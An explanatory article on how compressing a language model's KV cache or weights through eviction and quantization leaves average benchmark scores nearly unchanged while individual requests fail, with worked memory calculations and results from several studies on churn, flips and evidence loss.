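# Rare severe failures in compressed language models: why average scores hide them and how they are detected

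## What changes when a language model runs with less memory?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its weights, the billions of numbers fixed in training, take up a constant amount of memory. A running model also needs memory for the text it is working on, and that part grows with every token. People who serve models to many users, or on long documents, often compress one or both by deleting stored data or rounding it to fewer bits. Average scores on standard tests may barely change after compression, yet some individual requests can fail badly. For example, the model may comply with a request it would have refused before, or call an outside program with a wrong argument. Most of the evidence on such failures comes from open models, many with 7 to 14 billion weights, so it may not apply to the largest commercial systems.

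### Attention and the KV cache

To pick the next token, a model needs information about all the earlier ones. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, that information passes through attention layers. Each layer computes three vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. It then compares the newest token's query with the key of every token so far. The better the match, the more of that token's value goes into the result. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, writes the operation as

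$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, and d_k is the length of a key vector. The softmax function turns the match scores into positive weights that add up to one. For a single new token with query q, the output is therefore a weighted average of the values:

$$\text{output}=\sum_i a_i v_i,\qquad a_i=\frac{e^{\,q\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d_k}}}{\sum_j e^{\,q\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k}}}$$

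A token's key and value stay the same when later tokens arrive, because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. The model can therefore compute these vectors once and store them in the KV cache for reuse. It fills the cache with the prompt's keys and values in a first pass, called prefill, then adds one entry for each generated token. Queries are not cached because each is used only in the current step. Without a cache, a model producing token 1,001 would have to process tokens 1 to 999 again, having just done so for token 1,000 (Hugging Face, *Mastering Long Contexts in LLMs with KVPress*, 2025). According to *KV Cache Compression and Its Infra Problems* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the work per step grows in proportion to the length of the text with a cache and with the square of the length without one.

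### How much memory the cache takes

The price of that speed is memory. For each token, every layer stores one key and one value per key-value head (a head is one of several attention computations that run side by side in a layer). Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta that appears in many compression studies, has 32 layers and 8 key-value heads, each key and value has 128 components, and each component usually takes 2 bytes. One token therefore adds

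2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 131,072 bytes, or 128 KiB.

The documentation of *kv-cache-size 0.1.1*, a small software library for this calculation, has the same figure. A text of 32,768 tokens ("32K") takes 4 GiB. If the operator keeps only a quarter of the entries (8,192), the memory falls to 1 GiB. Each conversation needs its own memory, so ten users with 32K tokens each need 40 GiB in total if all entries are kept.

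Llama 3 models have fewer key-value heads than query heads, partly to make the cache smaller (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). The 8B model has 32 query heads, and its cache would be four times as large if it had as many key-value heads. Cache size varies widely between models. Raschka, who keeps an online gallery of model designs, calculates 144 KiB per token for Qwen3-8B, about 69 KiB for the far larger DeepSeek V3, and 24 KiB for Qwen3-Next, in which only one layer in four has a cache that grows with the text. A "quarter of the cache" is therefore a different number of bytes in each model, and cutting the cache by the same fraction may affect models differently, since some designs already have a reduced cache before compression.

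For short prompts, the weights take up most of the memory, about 15 GB for Llama 3.1 8B by Hugging Face's figures. At a context of 128K tokens, the key-value cache alone takes 16 GiB. Evicting half of it cut peak memory from 45 GB to 37 GB, roughly the expected 8 GiB saving.

### Eviction and quantization

Operators have three main ways to save memory, and each one changes something different in the weighted average above.

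The first is eviction, which deletes the cached entries of some tokens. Those tokens drop out of both sums, and the softmax spreads their share of the weight over the remaining tokens. The methods below delete entries permanently, so a later step cannot recover an evicted entry it needs. Four methods recur throughout the literature, and they differ in how they choose which entries to delete.

- StreamingLLM, from Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, retains the first few tokens and a window of the most recent ones, whatever they contain.
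- H2O, from Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2023) in the paper *H2O*, retains recent tokens plus the older tokens that have accumulated the most attention so far.
- SnapKV, from Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) in the paper *SnapKV*, uses the attention that the last stretch of the prompt pays to everything before it, and retains the highest-scoring positions along with some of their neighbours.
- TOVA, from Oren, Hassid and colleagues (2024) in *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs*, drops the token with the lowest current attention score at each step once the cache is full.

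Which tokens a model keeps in its cache can matter far more than how many it keeps. Xiao and colleagues ran Llama-2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens with a cache of 1,024 entries. They measured perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts a text, averaged over its tokens (lower is better). Perplexity was 5,158 when the cache held only the latest 1,024 tokens, and 5.40 when it used the same amount of memory to hold the first four tokens and the latest 1,020.

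KV-cache quantization keeps every token in the attention sums but stores approximate keys and values. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values and a 2-bit number only four, so the software typically stores a scale for each small group of numbers and rounds each number to the nearest step on that scale. Going from 16 bits to 8 halves the size of the cache, and vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, supports 8-bit caches.

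Weight quantization rounds the network's parameters instead. It affects every computation in the model, on short prompts as much as on long ones, and it doesn't shrink the cache unless the operator compresses that too. Mao and colleagues give the example of Qwen3-32B with 4-bit weights, which fits on a 24 GB graphics card but crashes after generating about 24,000 tokens because the cache has filled the remaining memory.

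Evicting an entry also does not always free its memory. Common serving software divides the cache into blocks of about 16 tokens and can free a block only when it is empty. In an example from Mao and colleagues, a method evicts 14,400 of 16,000 tokens during generation, but the remaining 1,600 are spread over about 1,000 blocks, so almost no memory is freed. The share of the cache that a method keeps is therefore a better guide to what the model can still use than to how much memory is saved.

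### What "50%" and "4-bit" refer to

"4-bit" is ambiguous unless the writer says whether it refers to the weights or the cache. "50%" is even more ambiguous because its meaning depends on the compression method. *KVDiagnosis* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2027) compared eight compression methods on Qwen3-8B and defined the settings according to the method. For the eviction methods, 50% meant keeping half the token positions. For ThinK, which shortens the key vectors, it meant keeping half the components of each key. ThinK keeps every position and leaves the values unchanged, so about three quarters of the bytes remain. The settings for cache quantization were bit widths, and 4 bits is a quarter of the usual 16.

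Compression settings with the same label can have very different effects. On one set of tests with prompts of about 16,000 tokens, TOVA at 50% lost 3.5% of the answers that the model had got right with its full cache, and quantizing the cache to 4 bits lost 2.9%. ThinK at 50% lost all of them, although it saved the least memory of the three.

Even among eviction methods, some papers report the share of the cache retained and others the share evicted. Chen, Geh and colleagues (2025), in *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression*, define the compression ratio as the evicted share. NVIDIA's *kvpress*, a toolkit that many of these studies use, does the same, so a ratio of 0.4 reduces five cached entries to three. Li and colleagues use "compression rate" for the share retained. The table shows how retaining a quarter of a 32,768-token cache is reported under each convention.

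| Source | Unit of the budget | A quarter retained |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | share retained | 25% |
| Li and colleagues | share retained of the prompt before its last stretch | about 0.25 |
| Oren and colleagues | number of entries, or a fraction of the full cache | 8,192, or 1/4 |
| Xiao and colleagues | first tokens + recent tokens | 4 + 8,188 |
| Chen and colleagues | share evicted | 0.75 |
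| NVIDIA | share evicted | 0.75 |

From here on, a percentage for eviction means the share of the cache retained. Implementations also differ in when they evict. TOVA as Oren and colleagues designed it evicts during generation, while NVIDIA's toolkit by default compresses the prompt once, before generation starts, whichever method the user picks. Two studies of "TOVA at 25%" may therefore have run different procedures.

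### The full-memory reference and budget-conditioned instability

Attributing a failure to compression requires knowing what the model would have done without it. The full-memory reference is the same model, with the same prompt and decoding settings, run without the compression under test. If cache compression is being tested and the deployed model already uses 4-bit weights, the reference uses 4-bit weights too. Qiu and colleagues run this reference once for each of their 2,600 prompts. They use greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next token; with random sampling, two runs could differ even at the same memory budget.

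The uncompressed model is the baseline for comparison, but its answers may also be wrong. In one set of tests, it answered about 18% of the prompts incorrectly.

Budget-conditioned instability is a change in the outcome of a single request when only the memory budget changes. The term is a descriptive label, not an established technical term, and does not specify a cause. In a hypothetical example, a user gives Llama-3.1-8B a 32,768-token supply contract and asks for the renewal deadline. An early clause sets the deadline at 14 March, but an amendment near the middle moves it to 14 May.

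| Cache retained | Entries | Cache size | Answer (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 32,768 | 4 GiB | 14 May |
| 75% | 24,576 | 3 GiB | 14 May |
| 50% | 16,384 | 2 GiB | 14 March |
| 25% | 8,192 | 1 GiB | The contract gives no deadline |

The user at 50% memory has no reason to doubt the answer. A flip is a change from one outcome at full memory to another after compression, and this one is harmful.

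Real cases look much the same, though Qiu and colleagues show theirs at only one memory budget. On one question that required combining several documents, the model answered 15 with its full cache but 10 when a method that evicts whole chunks of text kept half of the cache. On another question, with ThinK at 50%, the model repeated the word "The" instead of giving the name "Groningen Meaning Bank".

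Across many requests, losses tend to grow as the memory budget shrinks. On RULER prompts of about 8,000 tokens, TOVA lost 1.2% of the previously correct answers at a 75% budget, 5.0% at 50% and 22.0% at 25%. But a single request may not follow this trend, and compression sometimes helps. With SnapKV at a 75% budget, the same model scored 31.5 on a set of questions about scientific papers, compared with 29.5 with the full cache.

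### The benchmarks

RULER is one of seven benchmarks, or standard test sets, that come up repeatedly in this literature.

- LongBench collects question answering, summarization and other tasks on long documents, in English and Chinese.
- RULER generates artificial tests at any chosen length, such as finding a planted fact or tracking the value of a variable through a long text.
- GSM8K consists of grade-school mathematics problems in words, each with a numerical answer.
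- IFEval gives instructions that a program can check, for instance a minimum number of words or a required format.
- AdvBench is a set of harmful requests that a safety-trained model ought to refuse.
- XSTest contains harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process, alongside unsafe ones for contrast; it reveals models that refuse too much.
- The Berkeley Function Calling benchmark tests whether a model calls the right function, with the right arguments, when it has outside tools to use.

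## How can the average stay the same while many answers change?

An average score can hide the damage from compression in three ways, all of which can affect the same benchmark score. Newly correct answers can offset newly wrong ones. A few requests that fail completely can have little effect on an average over thousands whose results do not change. A large drop on one task can also be averaged with very small drops on others.

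### Gains that cancel losses

Command R+, a model from the company Cohere, solved 69.5% of the GSM8K mathematics problems at its usual 16-bit precision. With its weights and intermediate values quantized to 8 bits, it solved exactly the same percentage. But Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, compared the two runs problem by problem and found that 12.4% of the answers had switched between correct and wrong. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so the percentages correspond to these counts:

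| | Correct after | Wrong after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct before | 835 | 82 | 917 |
| Wrong before | 82 | 320 | 402 |
| Total | 917 | 402 | 1,319 |

Let b be the share of all questions that the model gets right before compression and wrong after it, and g the share that it gets wrong before and right after. Then

$$\text{net change}=g-b,\qquad \text{churn}=g+b.$$

Here b and g are both 6.2%, so the net change is zero and the churn is 12.4%. The two accuracies give only the totals in the margins of the table, and many different tables have the same totals.

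Dutta and colleagues introduced this count as a measure for compressed language models and called it "flips". It is the same quantity as churn, the share of all questions whose answers change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. It leaves out changes from one wrong answer to another, which would raise their multiple-choice figures by 20 to 40%. They found the same pattern in most of the methods they tested. The table shows their results for 4-bit weight quantization with a method called AWQ on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions.

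| Chat model | Accuracy at 16 bits | Net change (points) | Churn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 47.2% | −0.62 | 7.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | 53.5% | −0.15 | 6.4% |
| Llama 2 70B | 63.2% | −0.76 | 4.1% |
| Yi 6B | 63.0% | −1.00 | 7.7% |
| Yi 34B | 74.9% | −0.68 | 4.5% |

Compression does not always cause high churn. When the researchers used a method called GPTQ to quantize only the weights, and only to 8 bits, churn on MMLU was between 0.3% and 1.4%.

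Gains can nearly offset losses because compression changes wrong answers more often than correct ones. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the model's margin, the difference in probability between its first and second choices. In the 70B Llama model, the margin averaged 0.76 when the answer was correct and 0.43 when it was wrong. Small disturbances more easily overturn a narrow lead, so one form of 4-bit quantization changed 5.0% of the correct answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones. Every changed correct answer became wrong, while about half of the changed wrong answers became correct, more than the third expected if the model had picked randomly among the other three options. Overall, 3.2% of all answers went from correct to wrong and 2.4% went from wrong to correct.

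Perplexity is also an average, so it can stay the same when a model predicts some tokens better and others worse. Dutta and colleagues added random noise to the logarithms of the token probabilities from Llama-2-13B-chat. At the highest noise level, the model's first choice was correct for 21.5% of tokens, down from 61.3%, while perplexity stayed at 5.70. They offer this only as an analogy for quantization, though the differences they measured in quantized models were also roughly symmetric around zero.

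### How common is cancellation?

Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, looked for the same effect in results that others had already published. The survey covers 1,707 comparisons, each between a model and its quantized version on one task, with models from 1.3 to 405 billion parameters. Median churn was 12.0% and the median net change, ignoring its sign, was 2.2 points, a ratio of about five. (If one instead calculates the ratio within each comparison and takes the median, it is 3.9. That calculation has to leave out comparisons with no net change.)

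The survey draws on two sources. Median churn was 13.7% across 1,398 comparisons from a public leaderboard, which involve community-made quantized versions of 2023-era models. It was 4.8% across 309 comparisons of a single vendor's Llama 3.1 models, so the newer models changed about a third as many answers. But the net change was smaller by almost the same factor, and churn was 5.2 times the net change in both groups.

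The quantized model and the original had identical accuracy in 145 of the comparisons, but they got different sets of questions right in 128 of those. Median churn across all 145 was 7.2%. In the most extreme case, an MMLU subject with 198 questions, the quantized model lost 34 correct answers and gained 34 others.

These figures describe only published evaluations. The leaderboard comparisons cover only models for which someone chose to submit both versions, and the vendor tested its own products. Many of the tests were also small, which makes exact ties more likely. The 34% churn in that one subject is therefore a poor guide to what an operator should expect.

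Singh also ran a controlled experiment comparing quantized models with each other. GPTQ and AWQ both use sample text, called calibration data, to decide how to round the weights. Singh used each to quantize Qwen2.5-7B to 4 bits, with five calibration samples, and tested the results on 1,000 GSM8K problems. GPTQ averaged 74.28% and AWQ 73.70%, a gap of 0.58 points. AWQ got 9.12% of the problems wrong that GPTQ had got right, and 8.54% right that GPTQ had got wrong. Neither model is the full-memory reference, so the 9.12% is not a rate of harmful flips. Replacing one model with the other would still change whether the answer was right on more than one problem in six.

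This was the most extreme of eight such comparisons. Churn was 30 times the gap between the methods, compared with a median of 12.7 times. In five of the eight, including this one, which method scored better depended on the calibration sample Singh used.

### Counting the answers that stay correct

Another way to read the two-by-two table is to look at the answers that survive. Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalency*, propose "correctness agreement", the share of all questions that both versions get right. For Command R+ it is 835 out of 1,319, or 63.3%. If A_before and A_after are the two accuracies and CA is the correctness agreement, then

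$$b=A_{\text{before}}-CA,\qquad \text{churn}=A_{\text{before}}+A_{\text{after}}-2\,CA.$$

Correctness agreement therefore gives the same information as churn once both accuracies are known. Rababah and colleagues use it to show that the accuracies alone only loosely constrain how much the two versions agree. Correctness agreement cannot exceed the lower accuracy or fall below the sum of the two minus 100%. If both versions score 60%, it can be anywhere from 20% to 60%. At 60%, the compressed model keeps every answer the original got right, while at 20% it gets two thirds of them wrong.

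Correctness agreement is hard to interpret without the original model's accuracy. A value of 60% means that compression preserved every correct answer if the original model scored 60%, but lost a quarter of them if it scored 80%.

### A few total failures among many unchanged requests

Correct and wrong are too coarse for many uses. A summary can be slightly worse or useless. Suppose each output gets a score U between 0 and 1. The loss on one request is then

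$$D=U_{\text{full}}-U_{\text{compressed}},$$

where U_full comes from the full-memory reference. D is positive if compression makes the output worse and negative if it makes it better. The difference between two average scores is the mean of D. A separate quantity is the probability that D exceeds a tolerance τ, written P(D > τ), which is the rate of material degradation. The mean does not determine it, as these invented cases with 1,000 requests show:

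| What happens | Mean loss | Requests that lose more than 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Every request loses 0.005 | 0.005 | 0 |
| 5 requests lose 1 and the rest lose nothing | 0.005 | 5 |
| 105 requests lose 1, 100 gain 1 and the rest do not change | 0.005 | 105 |

In the first case, users probably wouldn't notice. In the second, five users get nothing useful, and a service with a million requests a day would produce 5,000 such failures daily. Each of the three cases would lower a benchmark score by half a point.

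If compression never improves an output, the share of requests that lose τ or more is at most the mean loss divided by τ. With a mean loss of 0.005 and a tolerance τ of 0.1, this limit is 5%, ten times the failure rate in the second case. The limit no longer holds when gains can offset losses, as in the third case.

When answers are scored only as correct or wrong, D can only be 1, 0 or −1. For any tolerance τ from 0 up to but not including 1, P(D > τ) is therefore b, the share of answers that break. The mean of D is b − g, where g is the share of answers that change from wrong to correct.

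### Large individual losses with a compressed KV cache

Dutta and colleagues, Singh, and Rababah and colleagues all tested quantized weights, mostly on short prompts. In *Rethinking Key-Value Cache Compression Techniques for Large Language Model Serving*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied compression of the KV cache and looked for individual failures that good average scores hide. They tested four methods on LongBench with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. KIVI and GEAR quantize the cache, while H2O and StreamingLLM evict entries from it. The two eviction methods each kept 512 entries, about 6% of the cache for an 8,192-token prompt.

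The researchers started from requests on which the model scored at least average with its full cache. A request became a "negative sample" if compression cut its score by more than 10%. When they considered several compression methods together, a request counted only if every method failed on it. The table compares the average scores on the whole benchmark with those on the negative samples.

| Requests | Full cache | KIVI | GEAR | H2O | StreamingLLM |
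|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of LongBench | 41.2 | 41.3 | 40.9 | 39.1 | 38.9 |
| Negative samples: summarization | 31.6 | 24.8 | 23.7 | 24.7 | 24.3 |
| Negative samples: question answering | 52.0 | 28.8 | 28.7 | 33.8 | 30.4 |
| Negative samples: code | 97.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 57.2 | 61.3 |

With KIVI, the overall average was slightly higher than with the full cache, but the score on the selected code tasks fell from 97.0 to 30.0. For Mistral-7B, the overall average also rose slightly with KIVI, from 33.3 to 33.4, while the score on the selected code tasks fell from 90.8 to 47.5.

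These numbers show how severe the losses can be, but not how often they occur. Gao and colleagues chose the requests because they had failed, which guaranteed low scores and excluded any requests that compression improved. Fifty failures would produce the same table whether they came from 100 requests or 100,000. Estimating a failure rate requires choosing the requests before seeing any outputs produced with compression, then counting the failures among all of them. KVDiagnosis comes closer to this by reporting the share of previously correct answers that each method loses.

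The losses that meet the 10% threshold also vary widely in importance. A summary that scored 31.6 meets it by dropping only about three points, which a change of wording might cause. A change of wording is much less likely to explain the fall in the code scores.

### One weak task among strong ones

Papers on cache eviction often report results on long documents. In *Can LLMs Maintain Fundamental Abilities under KV Cache Compression?*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025) found larger losses on arithmetic than on a long-document benchmark or questions of general knowledge. The table gives the mean accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct across five eviction methods. CommonsenseQA is a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning.

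| Cache retained | MMLU | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 68.8% | 77.5% | 79.5% |
| 40% | 68.8% | 77.5% | 77.1% |
| 20% | 68.8% | 76.2% | 69.2% |
| 10% | 68.4% | 72.5% | 51.4% |

With a tenth of the cache, the model lost 0.6% of its MMLU score and 35.3% of its GSM8K score. Because MMLU has more than ten times as many questions, accuracy on the two sets pooled together would fall only 2.8 points, from 69.7% to 66.9%, while the GSM8K score alone falls by 28 points. Giving each task equal weight would reveal more of the damage in this example, but the average would still hide a failure on one task out of twenty.

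Liu and colleagues connect the difference to the worked examples in the prompt. Eight examples raised the full-cache score on GSM8K from 29.0% to 79.5%, while five examples raised the MMLU score only from 62.6% to 68.8%. A model that depends on the examples can lose more accuracy when their cache entries are removed.

Prompt length probably matters as well. With 10% of the cache retained, GSM8K accuracy fell from 71.5% to 4.5% when the prompt contained one example, but only from 82.4% to 68.7% when it contained fifty. A tenth of a short prompt's cache is very few entries, so the contrast between arithmetic and long documents may come partly from prompt length rather than from arithmetic itself.

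The GSM8K figures are averages across compression methods. At 10% retained, accuracy ranged from 45.0% with H2O to 65.7% with ChunkKV, which keeps or evicts whole chunks of text. A drop of 28 points is also a net change, so at least 28% of the problems went from correct to wrong, and more did if the model also solved some problems it had previously failed.

### Are the flips just noise?

Flips in both directions could be harmless noise. If a model scores options B and C almost equally, its choice before compression is nearly arbitrary, and little is lost if compression changes it. Dutta and colleagues found some support for this, since answers changed most often where the top two options were close. In that case, the two versions are about equally good for a user with many similar questions of equal importance. Dutta and colleagues accept that accuracy may be sufficient when the real task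 closely resembles the benchmark.

Some churn does not come from compression. Singh took one unchanged model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and varied the setup of the test software. A different rule for extracting the final answer moved its GSM8K accuracy from 23.2% to 56.6%, although the model's output was identical. Across five changes to the setup, churn was 0.8 to 1.6 times as large as when the model was replaced with a quantized one. The test was small and exploratory, but it means that a churn figure is hard to interpret unless both runs used exactly the same scoring. It also helps to know how much the full-memory model's answers change between two runs.

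The objection is weaker for long answers, where one changed token can alter everything after it. Dutta and colleagues tested this with MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations that GPT-4 graded out of ten. The 70B Llama model scored 7.43 at 16 bits, 7.06 at 8 bits and 7.02 at 4 bits, although its MMLU accuracy had stayed within one point. When a user asked for a list of books published after 1980, the 4-bit version included some from 1954. But the researchers picked such examples by hand. The 13B model also scored higher at 4 bits than at 16, which they attribute to noise in GPT-4's grading. They describe flips as a warning that a model's behaviour has changed, which may or may not lead to worse results in practice.

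The objection fails when the two directions have different costs. If each broken answer costs c_b and each gained answer is worth c_g, the expected cost per request is

$$c_b\,b-c_g\,g.$$

Net change in accuracy is a fair summary only if a gained correct answer does as much good as a lost one does harm. Suppose that in every 1,000 requests, compression makes a model answer two requests it used to refuse, one dangerous and one harmless. The accuracy of its refusals is unchanged. But if the dangerous answer does 100 times as much harm as the harmless one does good, the net harm per 1,000 requests is 99 times the good done by the harmless answer. The model may well have been unsure about both requests, which would help explain why its answers changed but has no bearing on how much harm they do. The benefit and the harm may also fall on different people, in which case the helpful answer doesn't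 compensate the person hurt by the dangerous one.

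## Why does less memory break some requests and not others?

Two requests can run on the same model with the same memory budget, and only one may fail. Whether a request fails depends largely on which parts of the prompt it needs and what the compression method does to those parts.

### Four routes to a wrong answer

Take the invented supply contract from earlier, in which an amendment moves the renewal deadline from 14 March to 14 May. A smaller cache can lead to the wrong date in four ways:

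- The method evicts the amendment, and the model has only the old date to go on.
- The method keeps the amendment but distorts its keys or values, for example by rounding them to 2 bits.
- The amendment survives, but the model pays too little attention to it. Compression changes the output of one layer, and the next layer computes its queries from that output, so a query may no longer match the right key.
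- One token changes early in the answer, and the model continues from there. An answer that opens with "Under the renewal clause" is more likely to end with the old date than one that opens with "As amended".

Deletion, distortion and lost attention all affect the attention calculation. A changed token arises later, when the model turns its final scores into text. Several of these can happen in the same request.

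Some requests tolerate more disturbance than others because, as with the multiple-choice answers earlier, a wide lead is harder to overturn than a narrow one. Suppose the top token's score is ahead of the runner-up's by m, and compression shifts every token's score by at most ε. Under greedy decoding, the choice can change only if

$$m\le 2\varepsilon.$$

A long answer contains more steps at which the lead might be small.

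### Why higher precision cannot restore deleted text

Qiu and colleagues point out that deletion and distortion need different remedies. Once a method has evicted the amendment, its terms are missing from the attention sum. Storing the remaining entries at 16 bits instead of 4 makes their terms more accurate but doesn't restore the missing ones. Keeping more tokens doesn't repair a key that rounding has distorted.

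The rule has an exception, because a token's cached vectors also contain information from earlier tokens. If a later sentence in the contract refers to the amendment, that sentence's keys and values may carry traces of the new date. *Understanding the Physics of Key-Value Cache Compression for LLMs through Attention Dynamics* (Ananthanarayanan, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2026) argues that if attention has no surviving route from the question to the answer tokens, the model cannot use the text and has to fall back on what it learned in training. The argument explicitly assumes that the model has not already copied the answer into other tokens that survive.

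Attention heads can also keep different tokens, which gives the model several chances to reach the same fact. If there are k separate routes to an answer token and each survives independently with probability at least p, the chance that at least one survives is at least

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

With eight routes, the chance that at least one survives is 99.6% if each has a 50% chance of surviving, 90% if each has a 25% chance, and 57% if each has a 10% chance. These figures assume that routes are lost independently, but heads often favour the same tokens, so the real chances are probably lower. Still, the calculation suggests why a model may cope with repeated cuts in memory and then get much worse.

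Ananthanarayanan and colleagues saw such a drop in five Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used passages about invented people, places and organisations, so the models could not answer from memory. The rate of made-up answers and the share of answer tokens that every head had evicted both rose sharply when about 10% of the cache remained. The two were strongly correlated, but both rise as the cache shrinks, so the correlation alone doesn't prove that deletion caused the errors.

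Some answers were wrong even though the relevant tokens had been kept. Simple classifiers trained on the model's internal state could often still identify the type of answer needed, such as a person or a location, when the model answered incorrectly. This is fairly weak evidence that the model still had the information, because the classifiers identified only the type of answer, not which person or location it was.

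### How often is the evidence missing?

Qiu and colleagues provide the most detailed count of failures by type. Their KVDiagnosis data set has 2,600 prompts: 1,100 RULER prompts at about 8,000 tokens, 1,100 at about 16,000, and 200 each from Qasper (questions about scientific papers) and HotpotQA (questions that combine several documents). They ran Qwen3-8B on every prompt with eight compression methods at three settings each, except for one setting that ThinK does not support, for a total of 59,800 compressed runs. The full-memory reference had answered correctly in 48,898 of these runs, and 12,520 of those (25.6%) were harmful flips.

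The 25.6% total includes very aggressive settings such as a 2-bit cache, so it is not the failure rate an operator should expect. Even at the mildest settings, the methods differed widely. With 75% of the cache retained, StreamingLLM broke about 31% of the correct RULER answers and ChunkKV about 17%. TOVA, SnapKV and AdaKV (which builds on SnapKV but lets some heads keep more tokens than others) with the same share retained, and 8-bit cache quantization, all stayed within 0.3 points of the full-memory model's average score of 90.0. But even among these four, harmful flips ranged from 0.8% (17 prompts) with the 8-bit cache to 2.0% (43 prompts) with SnapKV, out of the 2,126 prompts that the full-memory model had answered correctly.

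SnapKV and TOVA also failed on largely different prompts, although their averages over all settings were similar, at 84.8 and 85.7 points. Qiu and colleagues found that, of the prompts that broke under at least one of the two methods, fewer than 39% broke under both in 11 of 12 combinations of benchmark and setting. The exception was Qasper at 25% retained, where the overlap was 70%, but this rests on only ten prompts. TOVA broke all ten and SnapKV broke seven of them. An operator who switches from one method to the other may therefore see little change in the average but a largely new set of failures.

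To find out what had gone wrong, the researchers checked what remained of the passages that contain the answer. RULER records where these are, and the question-answering data sets mark the supporting text. For each layer and key-value head, a passage counted as covered if at least half of its tokens survived. Coverage is the average over layers, heads and passages. The researchers also fed the model the correct answer token by token and measured how much less probable compression made it. Fixed rules then sorted the 12,520 failures:

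| What the measurements showed | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Coverage below 50% | 40.3% |
| Coverage from 50% to 90% | 22.9% |
| Coverage of at least 90%, but the correct answer much less probable | 0.2% |
| All positions kept by design, but the correct answer much less probable | 17.0% |
| Evidence available, but attention to it less than half the full-memory level | 0.8% |
| Evidence available and the correct answer about as probable as before | 3.2% |
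| More than one of these signs | 12.4% |
| None of these signs | 3.2% |

The top two rows together make up 63.2% of the failures. The 17.0% comes from ThinK and cache quantization, which keep every position, so coverage doesn't apply to them. Of the other methods' failures, about 94% had coverage below 90%.

Poor coverage in the failures is not enough to show that deletion is the main cause, because a method that keeps a quarter of the tokens will also have poor coverage on many requests it gets right. A better test is whether coverage was worse in failures than in successes. Qiu and colleagues compared the failures with 4,936 compressed runs that stayed correct. In a random pair of one failure and one success, the failure had the lower coverage about 75% of the time, where 50% would be chance. Lost evidence therefore helps explain which requests break, though many survive the same loss.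 The drop in rank of the correct token separated the two groups better, at 87%, as expected from a measure so close to the answer itself.

The shares also depend on the mix of methods and settings. StreamingLLM, which keeps tokens regardless of their content, accounts for 27% of the failures on the shorter RULER prompts. The failures at mild settings look different for the methods that did well there. When TOVA kept 75% of the cache, it broke only 12 of the shorter RULER prompts and 9 of the longer ones, and average coverage in these failures was 96% and 93%. The 8-bit cache broke 9 and 4, with the correct answer almost as probable as before. Because most of the evidence remained in these cases, a close choice between two tokens is a more likely explanation than a missing passage, although the measurements don't establish it.

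A correct answer can remain probable even when the model writes a wrong one, because the probability test gives the model the correct preceding tokens at each step. In normal use, the model continues from its own output. In one case with a 2-bit cache, the test showed no change, but the model wrote "subsidy" where it had written "vendor" with full memory.

Qiu and colleagues repeated part of the study on two other models. Harmful flips on the question-answering prompts rose between the mildest and most aggressive settings, from 8.9% to 38.7% for Qwen3-8B, from 7.7% to 29.5% for Falcon3-7B and from 2.1% to 15.9% for the 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small. Coverage fell similarly in all three. The effect of cache quantization differed much more between models. In failures on the longer RULER prompts, quantization made the correct answer far less probable in Qwen but hardly changed its probability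 in Mistral. Results about deletion may therefore carry over to other models better than results about rounding.

### Does more attention to the evidence repair the answer?

In one example of lost attention, the model failed to copy a long identifier correctly. KeyDiff, which evicts tokens with similar keys, kept 75% of the cache. Coverage was 96%, but attention to the identifier fell to 1.5% of its full-memory level. The model copied the first four groups of characters correctly but wrote the last group as 7e8c1d9e4bf2 instead of 7e8c19d14bf2.

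Qiu and colleagues tested whether more attention would help in the 104 failures where low attention was the only sign of trouble. Of these, 96 occurred again in the test setup. Without changing the cache, they added log 4 to the match scores of the surviving evidence tokens. This multiplies those tokens' weights by four before the softmax rescales all weights to sum to one. Evidence that had 5% of the attention would then get about 17%.

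The evidence boost repaired 28 of the 96 answers, or 29.2%. As a control, the researchers boosted the same number of tokens that were not evidence, and this repaired 6 answers, or 6.3%. The difference of 22.9 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance, with a 95% confidence interval from 14.6 to 32.3 points. The evidence boost damaged only 3 of 92 comparable answers that had been correct.

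The experiment shows that in some failures the cache still held enough information for a correct answer, but the model did not use it. This is better evidence of cause than the coverage figures, because the researchers changed one thing and compared the result with a control. But the boost left 68 answers wrong, and the failures it addressed are under 1% of the total. A repair also doesn't prove that low attention was the original fault, since four times the weight on the right passage might also make up for slightly distorted values. The boost is useful for studying failures but is not a ready-made fix, because the researchers knew where the evidence was, and in a deployed system that location is usually unknown.

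### Text that becomes important only later

Eviction methods have to select what to keep before it is clear what the model will need. *KVFetch* (Dong, 2026) describes copying as a case where this works particularly badly. To copy an invoice number, a model needs its digits one after another, but before the copying starts, nothing marks the middle digits as important. Eviction methods may keep the beginning of the number, which is enough for the model to find it, and delete the rest.

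One RULER task requires the model to copy such an identifier from a text of about 16,000 tokens. Qwen2.5-7B scored 99.2 out of 100 with its full cache, but 0.8 with 20% of the cache retained, under both H2O and SnapKV. On average, the model got 31 tokens right before its first mistake with the full cache, 5 with H2O, and 11 with an improved version of SnapKV. Even with 40% of the cache retained, the improved version scored only 3.2.

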